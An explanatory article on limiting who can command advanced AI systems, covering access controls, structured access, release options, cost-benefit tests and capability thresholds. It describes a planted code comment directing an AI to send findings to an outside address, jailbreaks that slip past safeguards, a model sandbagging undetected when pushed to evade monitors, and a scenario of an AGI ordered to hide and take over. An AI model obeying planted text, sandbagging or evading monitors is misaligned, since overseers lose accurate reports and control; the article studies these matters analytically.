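# Limiting who can command advanced AI systems: capability thresholds and access controls

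## What it means to limit whose commands an AI follows

An access control is a rule about who may use an AI system or one of its capabilities. The service through which people reach the system can enforce the rule, and so can the system itself, to a limited extent. The subject has grown with general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, from summarising a contract to writing software, because some of those tasks can do serious damage. A company might let anyone ask its system to explain a legal clause, but give help with breaking into a computer network only to vetted users, meaning people or organisations it has approved after checking their identity, role or purpose.

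An AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer, the organisation that builds the model, trains it on huge collections of data instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The finished model is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy.

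The developer can share those files or keep them. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and people send requests over the internet, either through a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send them. With open weights, the developer publishes the files for anyone to download, run and change. People often call such models "open source", though most come without the training data and training code. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out.

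An operator builds a product on a hosted model, such as a tutoring app or a tool for programmers, and the user is whoever uses that product. The operator is often a separate company from the developer, but the developer can also be the operator, as when it runs its own chat service.

Many of the capabilities at issue are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a bank's security team looks for software flaws to repair them, but a thief can use the same flaws to break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The uplift from such a system is how much it raises a person's chance of success compared with the other tools they could use. If a free scanning program would have found the flaw, the uplift is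 close to zero. Uplift can also differ a great deal between two people using the same model.

Developers try to stop or detect misuse with safeguards. Some are trained into the model's weights, so that it refuses certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as monitoring for patterns of abuse, or classifiers, which are separate programs that sort requests or answers into categories such as permitted and restricted. Developers increasingly combine several safeguards, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate, sometimes just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps that look harmless.

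### Three limits on one request

Talk of "restricting AI" tends to run together three things: who may reach the model at all, which capabilities are unlocked for whom, and which of the text reaching the model counts as a command. (How capable anyone should make a system in the first place is a separate matter again. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that the usual quarrel over open and closed models confuses that decision with the decision about who may obtain a given capability.)

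Suppose a user gives a hosted model the source code of a program and asks it to test the code for flaws an attacker could exploit.

A user first needs access to the model. The provider may require an account, turn people away because of their age or country, or restrict the model to a short list of organisations. This limit is blunt because it applies before anyone has looked at the request. Someone who is turned away gets no help with any task, whether it is finding flaws or writing a birthday poem.

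Once a user has access, the service can still limit what it does for that person. It may answer ordinary programming questions for everyone but restrict who can get working attack code. When a classifier flags a message as being about exploitable flaws, the service checks the account that sent it. A vetted security researcher gets the full analysis, including a demonstration that the flaw works. An unvetted user who sends the same message gets general advice on writing safer code, or a refusal.

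The pasted code may also contain instructions. Suppose a previous programmer left a comment in it telling any AI system that reads the file to send its findings to an outside address. The user is entitled to use the system and to get the analysis, but doesn't know the comment exists. The model receives both the comment and the user's request as text, so some rule has to settle which text comes from a principal, a party whose instructions the model should follow, and which is only material to work on. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for how its models should behave, names OpenAI, developers (operators, in the sense above) and users as sources of instructions, each with its own level of authority. In the ranking that thezvi gives in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, untrusted text comes last. Under the version of the rules that OpenAI (2025) published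 in October 2025, the model should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer partial answer.

The distinction between these limits matters because each can fail while the others hold. Strict admission does not stop a model from obeying the planted comment. A model that ignores every planted comment will still give an exploit to a thief with an account if nobody has restricted that capability. A failure in one limit can also undermine another. If planted text can pass as a command, an outsider can use a vetted user's privileges by leaving instructions where that user's model will read them.

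### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the standard account of how a developer can impose such limits. Under structured access, users interact with an AI system at arm's length, through controls designed to prevent them from using it harmfully or escaping the restrictions by altering or rebuilding it. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order, which screen the orders and send customers the DNA but keep the printer.

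On this account the developer has to restrict two things. The obvious one is use, which covers who may use the system, for what purposes, and with which capabilities. The developer can build these controls into the software or into the procedures around it. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could keep that text and deny access to anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Denying access has the advantage that everyone else keeps a model that knows some medicine.

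Limiting whose commands an AI follows also means restricting who can modify or reproduce it. A user who has the weights can retrain the model to do what the developer had trained it to refuse, and a user who has the training code and data can build a new version without the restrictions. So the developer keeps all of these private and defends its servers against theft. It may also cap the number of queries per user, because someone who collects enough of the model's answers can use them to train a copy.

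Hosting makes both kinds of restriction practical because people can use a model without getting its weights. A file of weights is information that people can copy and inspect, and also a tool they can run on the right computer, so publishing it hands over both. Publishing only part of the information doesn't help much, because there is seldom a part that permits only the good uses. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had the complete system.

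A provider that offers its model through an API can set rules, monitor whether users follow them and cut off those who don't. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, a text-generating model it offered through an API from 2020. It treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam) and judged others case by case (writing social media posts). Operators could restrict the model further. For example, an operator could put each question into a template of examples in which a chatbot answers mathematics questions but declines one about a presidential election, hoping the model would follow the pattern. Because every prompt passed through the API, OpenAI could in principle notice if the operator later loosened the template.

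A host can also change the rules after release. If it discovers serious harm, it can narrow what the model offers or withdraw it. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this ability to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, it is too late to reverse them.

Most of these controls are lost when the model runs on the user's own machine. The provider cannot see the requests, so it would not notice a user who submits a hundred other people's programs for flaw-testing in one night. It also cannot revoke the copy or make anyone install a repaired version. A classifier that ran beside the hosted model is absent unless the new owner chooses to run one. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but the owner can try to train them away, and also decides which text the model receives as authoritative. Toh and Jain add that people can pass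 on a changed copy and change it again without the developer knowing.

Engineers have looked for ways to keep some control over local copies. One method adds weights that don't affect performance until someone modifies the model, when performance changes drastically. Another encrypts the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, which the developer can store on trusted hardware. Shevlane calls local control "an uphill struggle" but wants more work on it, mainly because some products, such as self-driving cars, can't rely on an internet connection and so have no alternative.

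Shevlane's argument is conceptual, and he had only a few early cases to draw on, chiefly GPT-3 and a Google service that recognises celebrities' faces. He does not measure how much misuse either arrangement prevented. The argument does establish a narrower point that is fairly hard to dispute, which is that a developer can still act after release if it keeps the weights but mostly cannot once it has published them.

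### From fully closed to fully open

Hosted access and open weights are parts of a wider range of options for releasing a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides that range into six levels.

| Release option | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or at most an announcement | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions or wider access over time | GPT-2 at its release (OpenAI) |
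| Hosted | Use through a simple interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Use from other software, sometimes with further training | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | GPT-2 today |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Staged release fits a little awkwardly here because it is more a timetable than a level of access, which is why GPT-2 appears twice. More open access generally lets outsiders study and audit a system more thoroughly, but it gives the developer less control over the risks.

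Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate choice from whether a model is hosted or downloadable, so either kind can be open to the public or reserved for approved people. Gating is weaker for downloads because any approved person can pass the files on. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman still considers gating a useful but unreliable barrier.

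Where a model sits on this range does not settle who can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people can do anything with it). Access depends on resources, on technical usability, and on whether the system is useful to the person, for instance in their language. The paper uses the example of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that anyone could download. Running it locally in a compressed form took at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices, before the cost of servers. At full precision the chips cost $300,000 or more, so few people could run the model at home. But outside companies hosted it for $5 per million input tokens (fragments of words), and a well-designed chat page opens a model to people with no technical training, including those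 who mean harm.

High running costs prevent some misuse. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced malicious actors, since serving and retraining such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But cost is a poor substitute for access control because it stops a small university laboratory but not a well-funded criminal group. Cost also becomes less of a barrier over time. Smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a strong open-weight model of early 2025, could already run on a personal computer.

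Developers' practice has shifted along this range since 2019. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions, citing fears of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model after nine months. By then the company had found minimal evidence of misuse, and students elsewhere had replicated the model. Shevlane does not count this as structured access, because anyone who downloaded a version could use it however they liked. In 2020 OpenAI gave approved users access to GPT-3 through a hosted interface, and in 2022 ChatGPT brought hosted access to the general public. By 2026 developers were running programmes that offered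 certain capabilities, such as finding software flaws, only to vetted users.

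## The argument that greater capability should narrow who may give commands

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic limited access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure (Schneier on Security, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026). The aim was to give defenders more time to harden their systems, according to Nolan (*Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, 2026).

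The general argument for a decision like this has five premises:

1. As AI systems become more capable, some of them will give a person a much better chance of causing serious harm than that person's other tools would.
2. If enough people can use such a system, some of them will want to cause that harm.
3. A system that reliably follows instructions will help those people as readily as it helps anyone else.
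4. Defences elsewhere, such as email filters, police work and vaccines, will not stop enough of the harm.
5. Restricting the capability to vetted users would prevent more harm than it costs in lost benefits and in vetting.

The conclusion is that only vetted users should have the capability. Most of the disagreement is about the last two premises. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them and that society is not ready to stop them, but she still rejects strict, indefinite restriction.

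### Many users, small chances

A widely used system can be dangerous even if almost everyone who tries to misuse it fails. Suppose that n people attempt an attack with the system's help and each has a chance q of success. Any one of them fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, so that one person's result has no bearing on another's, all n fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^n. For 100 attackers:

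| Each attacker's chance of success (q) | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | about 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 63% | 1 |

In the middle row, each attacker has a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding, but the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly one in ten. So even if a typical attacker would fail, a developer can't conclude that the model is safe.

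Real attackers share tools, so their chances of success are not independent. If one publishes a method, everybody's chances can rise on the same day. In an extreme case, there is a 1% chance that a working method exists, and all 100 attackers succeed if it does and fail if it doesn't. Each attacker still has a 1% chance, but the chance of at least one success is 1%, compared with 63% if the attackers were independent. The average number of successes is one in both cases. This kind of dependence makes a year with no successful attacks more likely, but it also makes a bad year much worse.

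The calculation is based on the assumption that there will be attackers. Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 philosophy paper, that a large population will always include some. He reasons that people's characters and circumstances vary so much that a small fraction would choose any given act, however destructive, whether from hatred, delusion, a wish to extort money or curiosity about what would happen. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would destroy civilisation even if they lost a great deal themselves.

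Bostrom illustrates this with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Hundreds of people might each destroy a city, even if no single person could easily destroy civilisation. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because other scientists would rediscover it, and glass is too common to confiscate.

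Harm that is hard to cause can still threaten civilisation if it is large enough. Bostrom imagines a world where a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive in such a world. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with one another. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable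 residual, but offers no measurement. That figure applies only to mass destruction. Far more people would commit fraud than would destroy a city, so anyone using the argument has to estimate the share of attackers separately for each kind of harm.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive over time. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely but extreme outcomes leads to bad policy, much as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. A new technology could break from the past trends in his first point, but that point still puts the burden of proof on those who claim that a given AI system has done so.

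Bostrom also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk of devastation from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, which weakens the case for access controls. The reduction is small because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. If that number could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the supply of attackers would prevent devastation only if the true number fell in a narrow range. By the same arithmetic, a restriction that kept out 80% of attackers would reduce the risk by roughly 12% to 23%. It would work much better against harms that add up, such as thefts from bank accounts, where keeping out 80% of equally able thieves would prevent about 80% of the losses.

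He is more hopeful about the early period of a dangerous technology, when only a small group, such as specialists in one type of laboratory, can use it. Screening those people could make a real difference for a few years, leaving time to prepare other defences. A new AI model that runs only on its developer's servers is in a similar position.

### Comparing harm avoided with benefit lost

Most decisions about access concern harms well short of the end of civilisation, and the developer needs some way to weigh them against what a restriction costs. Over a fixed period, such as a year, a restriction is worth having when

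N · m · (1 − L) · U · H > B + C

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of users | 100 million |
| m | Share of them who intend the harm | One in a million |
| L | Share of those people who get in anyway | 0.2 |
| U | Uplift, the added chance of success the system gives each of them | 0.001 |
| H | Harm from each success | $10 billion |
| B | Benefit that legitimate users lose | $400 million |
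| C | Cost of vetting | $250 million |

These figures are invented to show how the test works. Of 100 million users, 100 intend the harm. The restriction keeps out 80 of them, each of whom would have gained an extra one-in-1,000 chance of success. The restriction therefore prevents an average of 0.08 successes a year, and at $10 billion each, the harm avoided is $800 million. The lost benefit and the cost of vetting total $650 million, so the restriction is worth having.

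Modest changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. If the uplift is 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the harm avoided falls to $400 million and the restriction costs more than it saves. The same happens if half the attackers get in anyway, perhaps with stolen accounts or through another company's model, because the harm avoided then falls to $500 million. With everything else fixed, the break-even uplift is about 0.0008 and the break-even L is 0.35.

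These margins are too small to measure in practice. Researchers can estimate uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, but distinguishing an added chance of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 by counting successes would take tens of thousands of participants. L is also hard to observe, because an attacker who has deceived the vetters looks like any other vetted user. On these figures the restriction prevents one attack every 12 or 13 years, so in most years critics could truthfully say that it had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and prevented no attacks.

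Because the test uses averages, it works even if attackers aren't independent. But it assumes that harms add up. If one success would be as bad as ten, multiplying the average number of successes by H overstates the harm the restriction prevents.

Hanson's worry about extreme cases also applies here. If the harm is $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, and the uplift is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the harm avoided is still $800 million. Someone might get evidence for the first pair of numbers, but there would be almost none for the second, and anyone who wanted a different answer could add or remove a zero. The test is most useful for finding which quantity a disagreement depends on, and least useful for calculating the harm from catastrophes that nobody has seen.

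Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, proposed an earlier version of this comparison, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They multiply two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio compares how strongly an intervention affects misuse with how strongly it affects legitimate use. (Their verbal definition turns the second ratio upside down, but their equation has it this way round.)

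In the invented example, misuse of the unrestricted system adds $1 billion of harm a year. Suppose legitimate use is worth $20 billion a year, and the restriction blocks 80% of the misuse and 2% of the legitimate use. The Value Ratio is 0.05 and the Targetedness Ratio is 40, so their product is 2. This means the harm avoided ($800 million) is twice the benefit lost ($400 million). If the restriction blocked 4% of legitimate use, the product would be 1, and the restriction would only break even before the cost of vetting.

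The inequality differs from Anderljung and Hazell's formula in two ways. It includes the cost of vetting, which they discuss separately. It also splits the harm of a misuse into uplift and harm per success, so that attacks people would have carried out just as well without the system don't count as harm prevented by a restriction.

Anderljung and Hazell consider restriction warranted when other interventions are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a way to limit misuse without limiting much other use. They don't treat it as the default, and they think it is often blunt because the developer must act before knowing what anyone will do with a model's answer.

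Anderljung and Hazell's clearest case is drug-discovery software. In 2021 two researchers altered MegaSyn, a program that proposes new molecules and normally penalises toxic ones, so that it favoured toxicity instead. Within a few hours, on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be more lethal than known chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such models only through a hosted service that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for scientists who need them to develop countermeasures. Few chemists would lose anything under this arrangement. But the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a determined group could build its own, though it would still need to do much more to turn the list into a weapon. Anderljung and Hazell suspect that controls on chemical suppliers matter more.

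### What an obedient system adds

Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which in one common sense means getting systems to do what people intend. According to the argument from obedience, success at this would not also deal with misuse, because an AI that reliably obeys is only as safe as whoever commands it.

Barak's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* describes a system that successful alignment might produce, whose only goal would be to follow both the intent and the wording of its instructions. It would also report accurately on what it did and why. Barak regards intelligence and obedience as independent, so a system could be able to cure cancer and still do as it was told. It would not need to love humanity, and it could still be capable of carrying out a harmful order. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger is the power that very advanced AI would confer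 and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes human control.

Seth Herd makes the most pessimistic version of this argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*. He expects the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking, to take orders from particular humans. If nobody prevents others from building more, the number of people commanding such systems will grow, and eventually one of them will tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd thinks whoever moves first probably wins, which gives even cautious commanders a reason to strike before someone else does.

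After discussing the essay with readers, Herd concluded that humanity could survive with a handful of these systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely. The many-users calculation illustrates why. Suppose each commander has a 1% chance per year, an invented figure, of giving a ruinous order. With 100 commanders, the chance of at least one such order in a year is 63%. With nine, the number of nuclear powers, the chance is under 9% in a year but about 93% over 30 years.

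This result depends heavily on the assumption that attackers have the advantage. One commenter on Herd's essay granted something like it for biotechnology but saw no reason to extend it to every other field. If defenders can usually contain an attack, a dangerous order need not lead to catastrophe. Barak relies on this possibility. He thinks the world can handle some AIs that obey bad people if the vast majority of the computing power running AI serves responsible actors and people have done the work to favour defence. Those conditions are much easier to meet than denying access to every dangerous person.

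Barak also argues against making the group of commanders too small. Governments have sometimes depended on people who disobeyed, such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose refusal to follow procedure may have averted a nuclear war. A government with an endless supply of intelligent, obedient agents would not face such refusals. For this and other reasons, Barak favours competition and wants companies to release their best models to the public instead of keeping them for internal use. The inequality above omits the harm that a privileged group could do because everyone else lacks the same tools. If the restricted capability is mass surveillance, for example, that harm belongs on the right-hand side with B and C, and it could be the largest term.

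### Stopping the harm somewhere else

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that most attempts to prevent misuse wrongly focus on the model. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, uses the example of phishing, where an attacker sends an email to trick someone into clicking a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message, such as a reminder about a deadline. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails too.

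Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem with biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would be about general laboratory work, so blocking them all would mean blocking bioengineering. They therefore want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of known malicious links, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

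Their argument is stronger against trained refusals than against access controls. A model can't tell a marketing department from a fraudster by reading a request, but a provider that has checked the customer might be able to. Narayanan and Kapoor see monitoring by the host as a potential advantage of closed models, because an account's history contains much more information than a single question. However, they noted in 2024 that there was little public evidence of how well this worked. In a short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe objects to the blanket form of their claim and argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system around it.

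Still, access controls would be a poor defense against phishing. B and C are large because millions of people write business emails. Vetting them all would be expensive, and turning them away would be a greater loss. U is small because an attacker who can't use the model can write the email by hand.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation is a brittle strategy because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls could rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect rivals to match the most capable systems within months. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Against biological attacks, for example, that includes screening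 orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which help whether or not the attacker used AI. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

In the invented example, a downstream defence that halved the damage from each successful attack would cut the harm avoided by the restriction to $400 million, and the restriction would no longer be worth its cost. But the defence has to be in place first. Hospitals and power companies need time and money to upgrade their computers, and an attacker can start using a new model the day it appears.

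Toner bases her alternative on this delay. A given level of capability is expensive for the first developers to reach, but reproducing it quickly becomes cheaper. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but would end up investigating anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to hold back a fixed capability forever would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

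Toner instead wants to use the gap between a capability's first appearance and its general availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During that time governments and companies could repair critical systems, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery. She favours limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models private for a while. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also presents adaptation as a complement to interventions on the capabilities themselves. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once.

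Downstream defences are a good argument against permanent restrictions but a much weaker one against temporary ones. The argument is weakest where no adequate defence is expected. Anderljung and Hazell point to nuclear weapons, which states try to keep from spreading because they are so hard to defend against once someone has them.

### Defenders gain too

As models get better at finding software flaws, the people who repair those flaws lose more by being shut out, so B rises along with U. Suppose a better model doubled the uplift in the invented example, raising the harm avoided to $1.6 billion. If the same improvement raised the lost benefit above $1.35 billion, the case for restriction would disappear, even though the model would be twice as useful to attackers. Greater capability therefore justifies narrower access only if the harm avoided grows faster than the benefit lost.

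Two historical cases give the defenders some support. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. For years these tools have found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them well partly because they had deeper access to their own systems than outsiders did, and fuzzers became a standard part of security work. In the second case, the US government tried to restrict encryption software because officials feared it would help criminals hide their communications. Courts and later administrations rolled back the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

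The same two authors acknowledge that the earlier transitions were painful. When computer worms first appeared, teenagers could bring down leading commercial websites. They also note that an attacker can cause harm without the slow organisational changes that legitimate adopters go through. Attackers can use a newly found flaw as soon as they have a working exploit, but defenders benefit only after someone has written a patch and others have installed it. According to Schneier on Security, Mythos Preview turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working exploits. If everyone had received the model on the same day, Firefox's developers would have been racing to fix the flaws before others used the model to exploit them.

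Selective access is meant to give defenders a head start. It keeps some of the benefit that a complete ban would lose, but how much depends on who gets access. Fifty large organisations can repair software that millions of people use, but they can't inspect the custom-built system of every hospital or town council. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with the weakest defences.

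A safer public version may not fill the gap. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Fable, which was supposed to offer similar ability to Mythos with more restrictions. Two security specialists writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reported that they rapidly "hit a wall" when using it for their work. Their report is anecdotal evidence of the kind of loss that B is supposed to count. By August Anthropic was widening access to the restricted line. It announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the newer Mythos 5 was available in its security product, along with a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

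### A model with good judgement

The argument from obedience depends on the system doing what it is told. Developers could instead build a system that considers the consequences of a request and refuses to help anyone cause serious harm. Such a system might not need a list of approved users.

A reader made roughly this case in response to Herd's later essay, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*. The reader argued that training a model to refuse certain requests gives it something like a reflex, which is easy to trick and can't cover the growing variety of ways to cause harm, and that a list of forbidden actions would soon become unmanageable. The only workable solution the reader saw was for the model to think through how a request might affect other people, which requires it to understand human values and apply them well. Herd agreed that models already understand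 those values fairly well, but he expects developers to keep putting obedience first, partly because they want to be able to correct or shut down a system whose values turn out wrong.

Better judgement would reduce the harm to be prevented. If a model recognised and refused half of the attacks it now assists, U would fall by half, and in the invented example the restriction's benefits would no longer outweigh its drawbacks. Better judgement would also avoid a weakness of vetting, since an approved person can still make a terrible request.

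One difficulty is that attackers can lie to the model or use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its training. Herd thinks limiting how many people have access would partly remedy this. Another difficulty is that attackers can try to train away the model's judgement if its weights are open, just as they can with refusals. A commenter on Herd's earlier essay observed that this is easy and reduces the model's ability only slightly.

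The other difficulty would remain even if nobody could trick the model. A hospital's security team and a thief can send the same request to test the same login page, and both can claim to work for the hospital. However good the model's judgment is, the text may not show which of them is telling the truth. The model could refuse both and leave the hospital without help, or assist both and help the thief. A provider that has confirmed the hospital's identity and its authority over the login page can give the model that information.

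## Setting the capability threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards or access limits begin to apply. Ideally, a developer would set it at the point where restricting a capability starts to prevent more harm than it causes, but nobody can observe that point before people have used the model. Developers and governments therefore rely on something they can measure. The options range from the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to count but only loosely related to danger, to evidence that someone has already done harm.

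### What could trigger a restriction

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both rules put duties on developers without limiting who could use a model.

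A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and two people who calculate it should get similar answers. But compute is an indirect measure of ability, and the same ability takes less compute each year as training methods improve. If the requirement halved every year, to take a hypothetical rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over three years, and an equally capable model could then fall well below the EU's threshold. A compute threshold also misses narrow systems such as MegaSyn, the drug-discovery program that listed thousands of toxins on a laptop. Toh and Jain would therefore use high compute as a reason to put a system in a stricter category, but wouldn't exempt a system because its compute was low.

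Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, come closer to measuring ability, and developers can run them quickly on each new model, but a model may already know the answers. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far it gets towards turning each one into a working attack. OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100%. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw and attacked through that one instead. OpenAI then wrote a second test using only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the improvement was real even if recall had inflated the perfect score.

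Scores can also be too low, because a model that refuses dangerous questions loses marks on ones it could have answered. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about the practical know-how that someone making a biological weapon would need. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. When the company counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is somewhere in between, so the test doesn't show whether the model is above the 80% threshold.

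Benchmarks also stop distinguishing slightly dangerous models from very dangerous ones once every new model gets nearly full marks. OpenAI has retired two tests of hacking ability because its newer models score near the top of both, and it is considering retiring two of its four tests of basic biological ability for the same reason.

In a dangerous-capability test, a model attempts something close to the harmful act in a controlled setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, built a simulated company network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld from the public, completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint (saved version) did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed the takeover of the same network in 7 of 10 attempts, and the earlier GPT-5.5 in 2 of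 10.

The two versions of Mythos Preview had only ten attempts each, so luck matters a lot. If they were equally able, a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 would still appear about 37% of the time. The simulation also has no defenders trying to remove the intruder, so success there doesn't mean the model could take over a well-guarded network. But even a success rate of 3 in 10 is high if an attacker can keep trying. Someone with five attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success, provided the failures didn't alert anyone.

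Test results of this kind don't by themselves determine who gets access. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available, with safeguards, even though the model completed the simulated attack more often than the one Anthropic withheld.

Such tests also may not reveal everything a model can do. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without the monitors detecting it. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it hides its abilities unprompted, but it makes a low score less reassuring.

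None of these tests includes a person, so they can't measure uplift directly, but a randomised trial can. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported one in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. Some worked with AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people compared with five.

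This is evidence against a large effect, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a modest one. A rough calculation from the published percentages can't exclude an increase of six or seven percentage points, which would double the success rate. Such a small trial couldn't detect the one-in-1,000 uplift in the earlier invented example. Its results also reached developers about half a year after the models it covered, and GPT-6 Astra came out seven months after that. Because the participants were novices, the trial provides little evidence about how much a model would help an expert.

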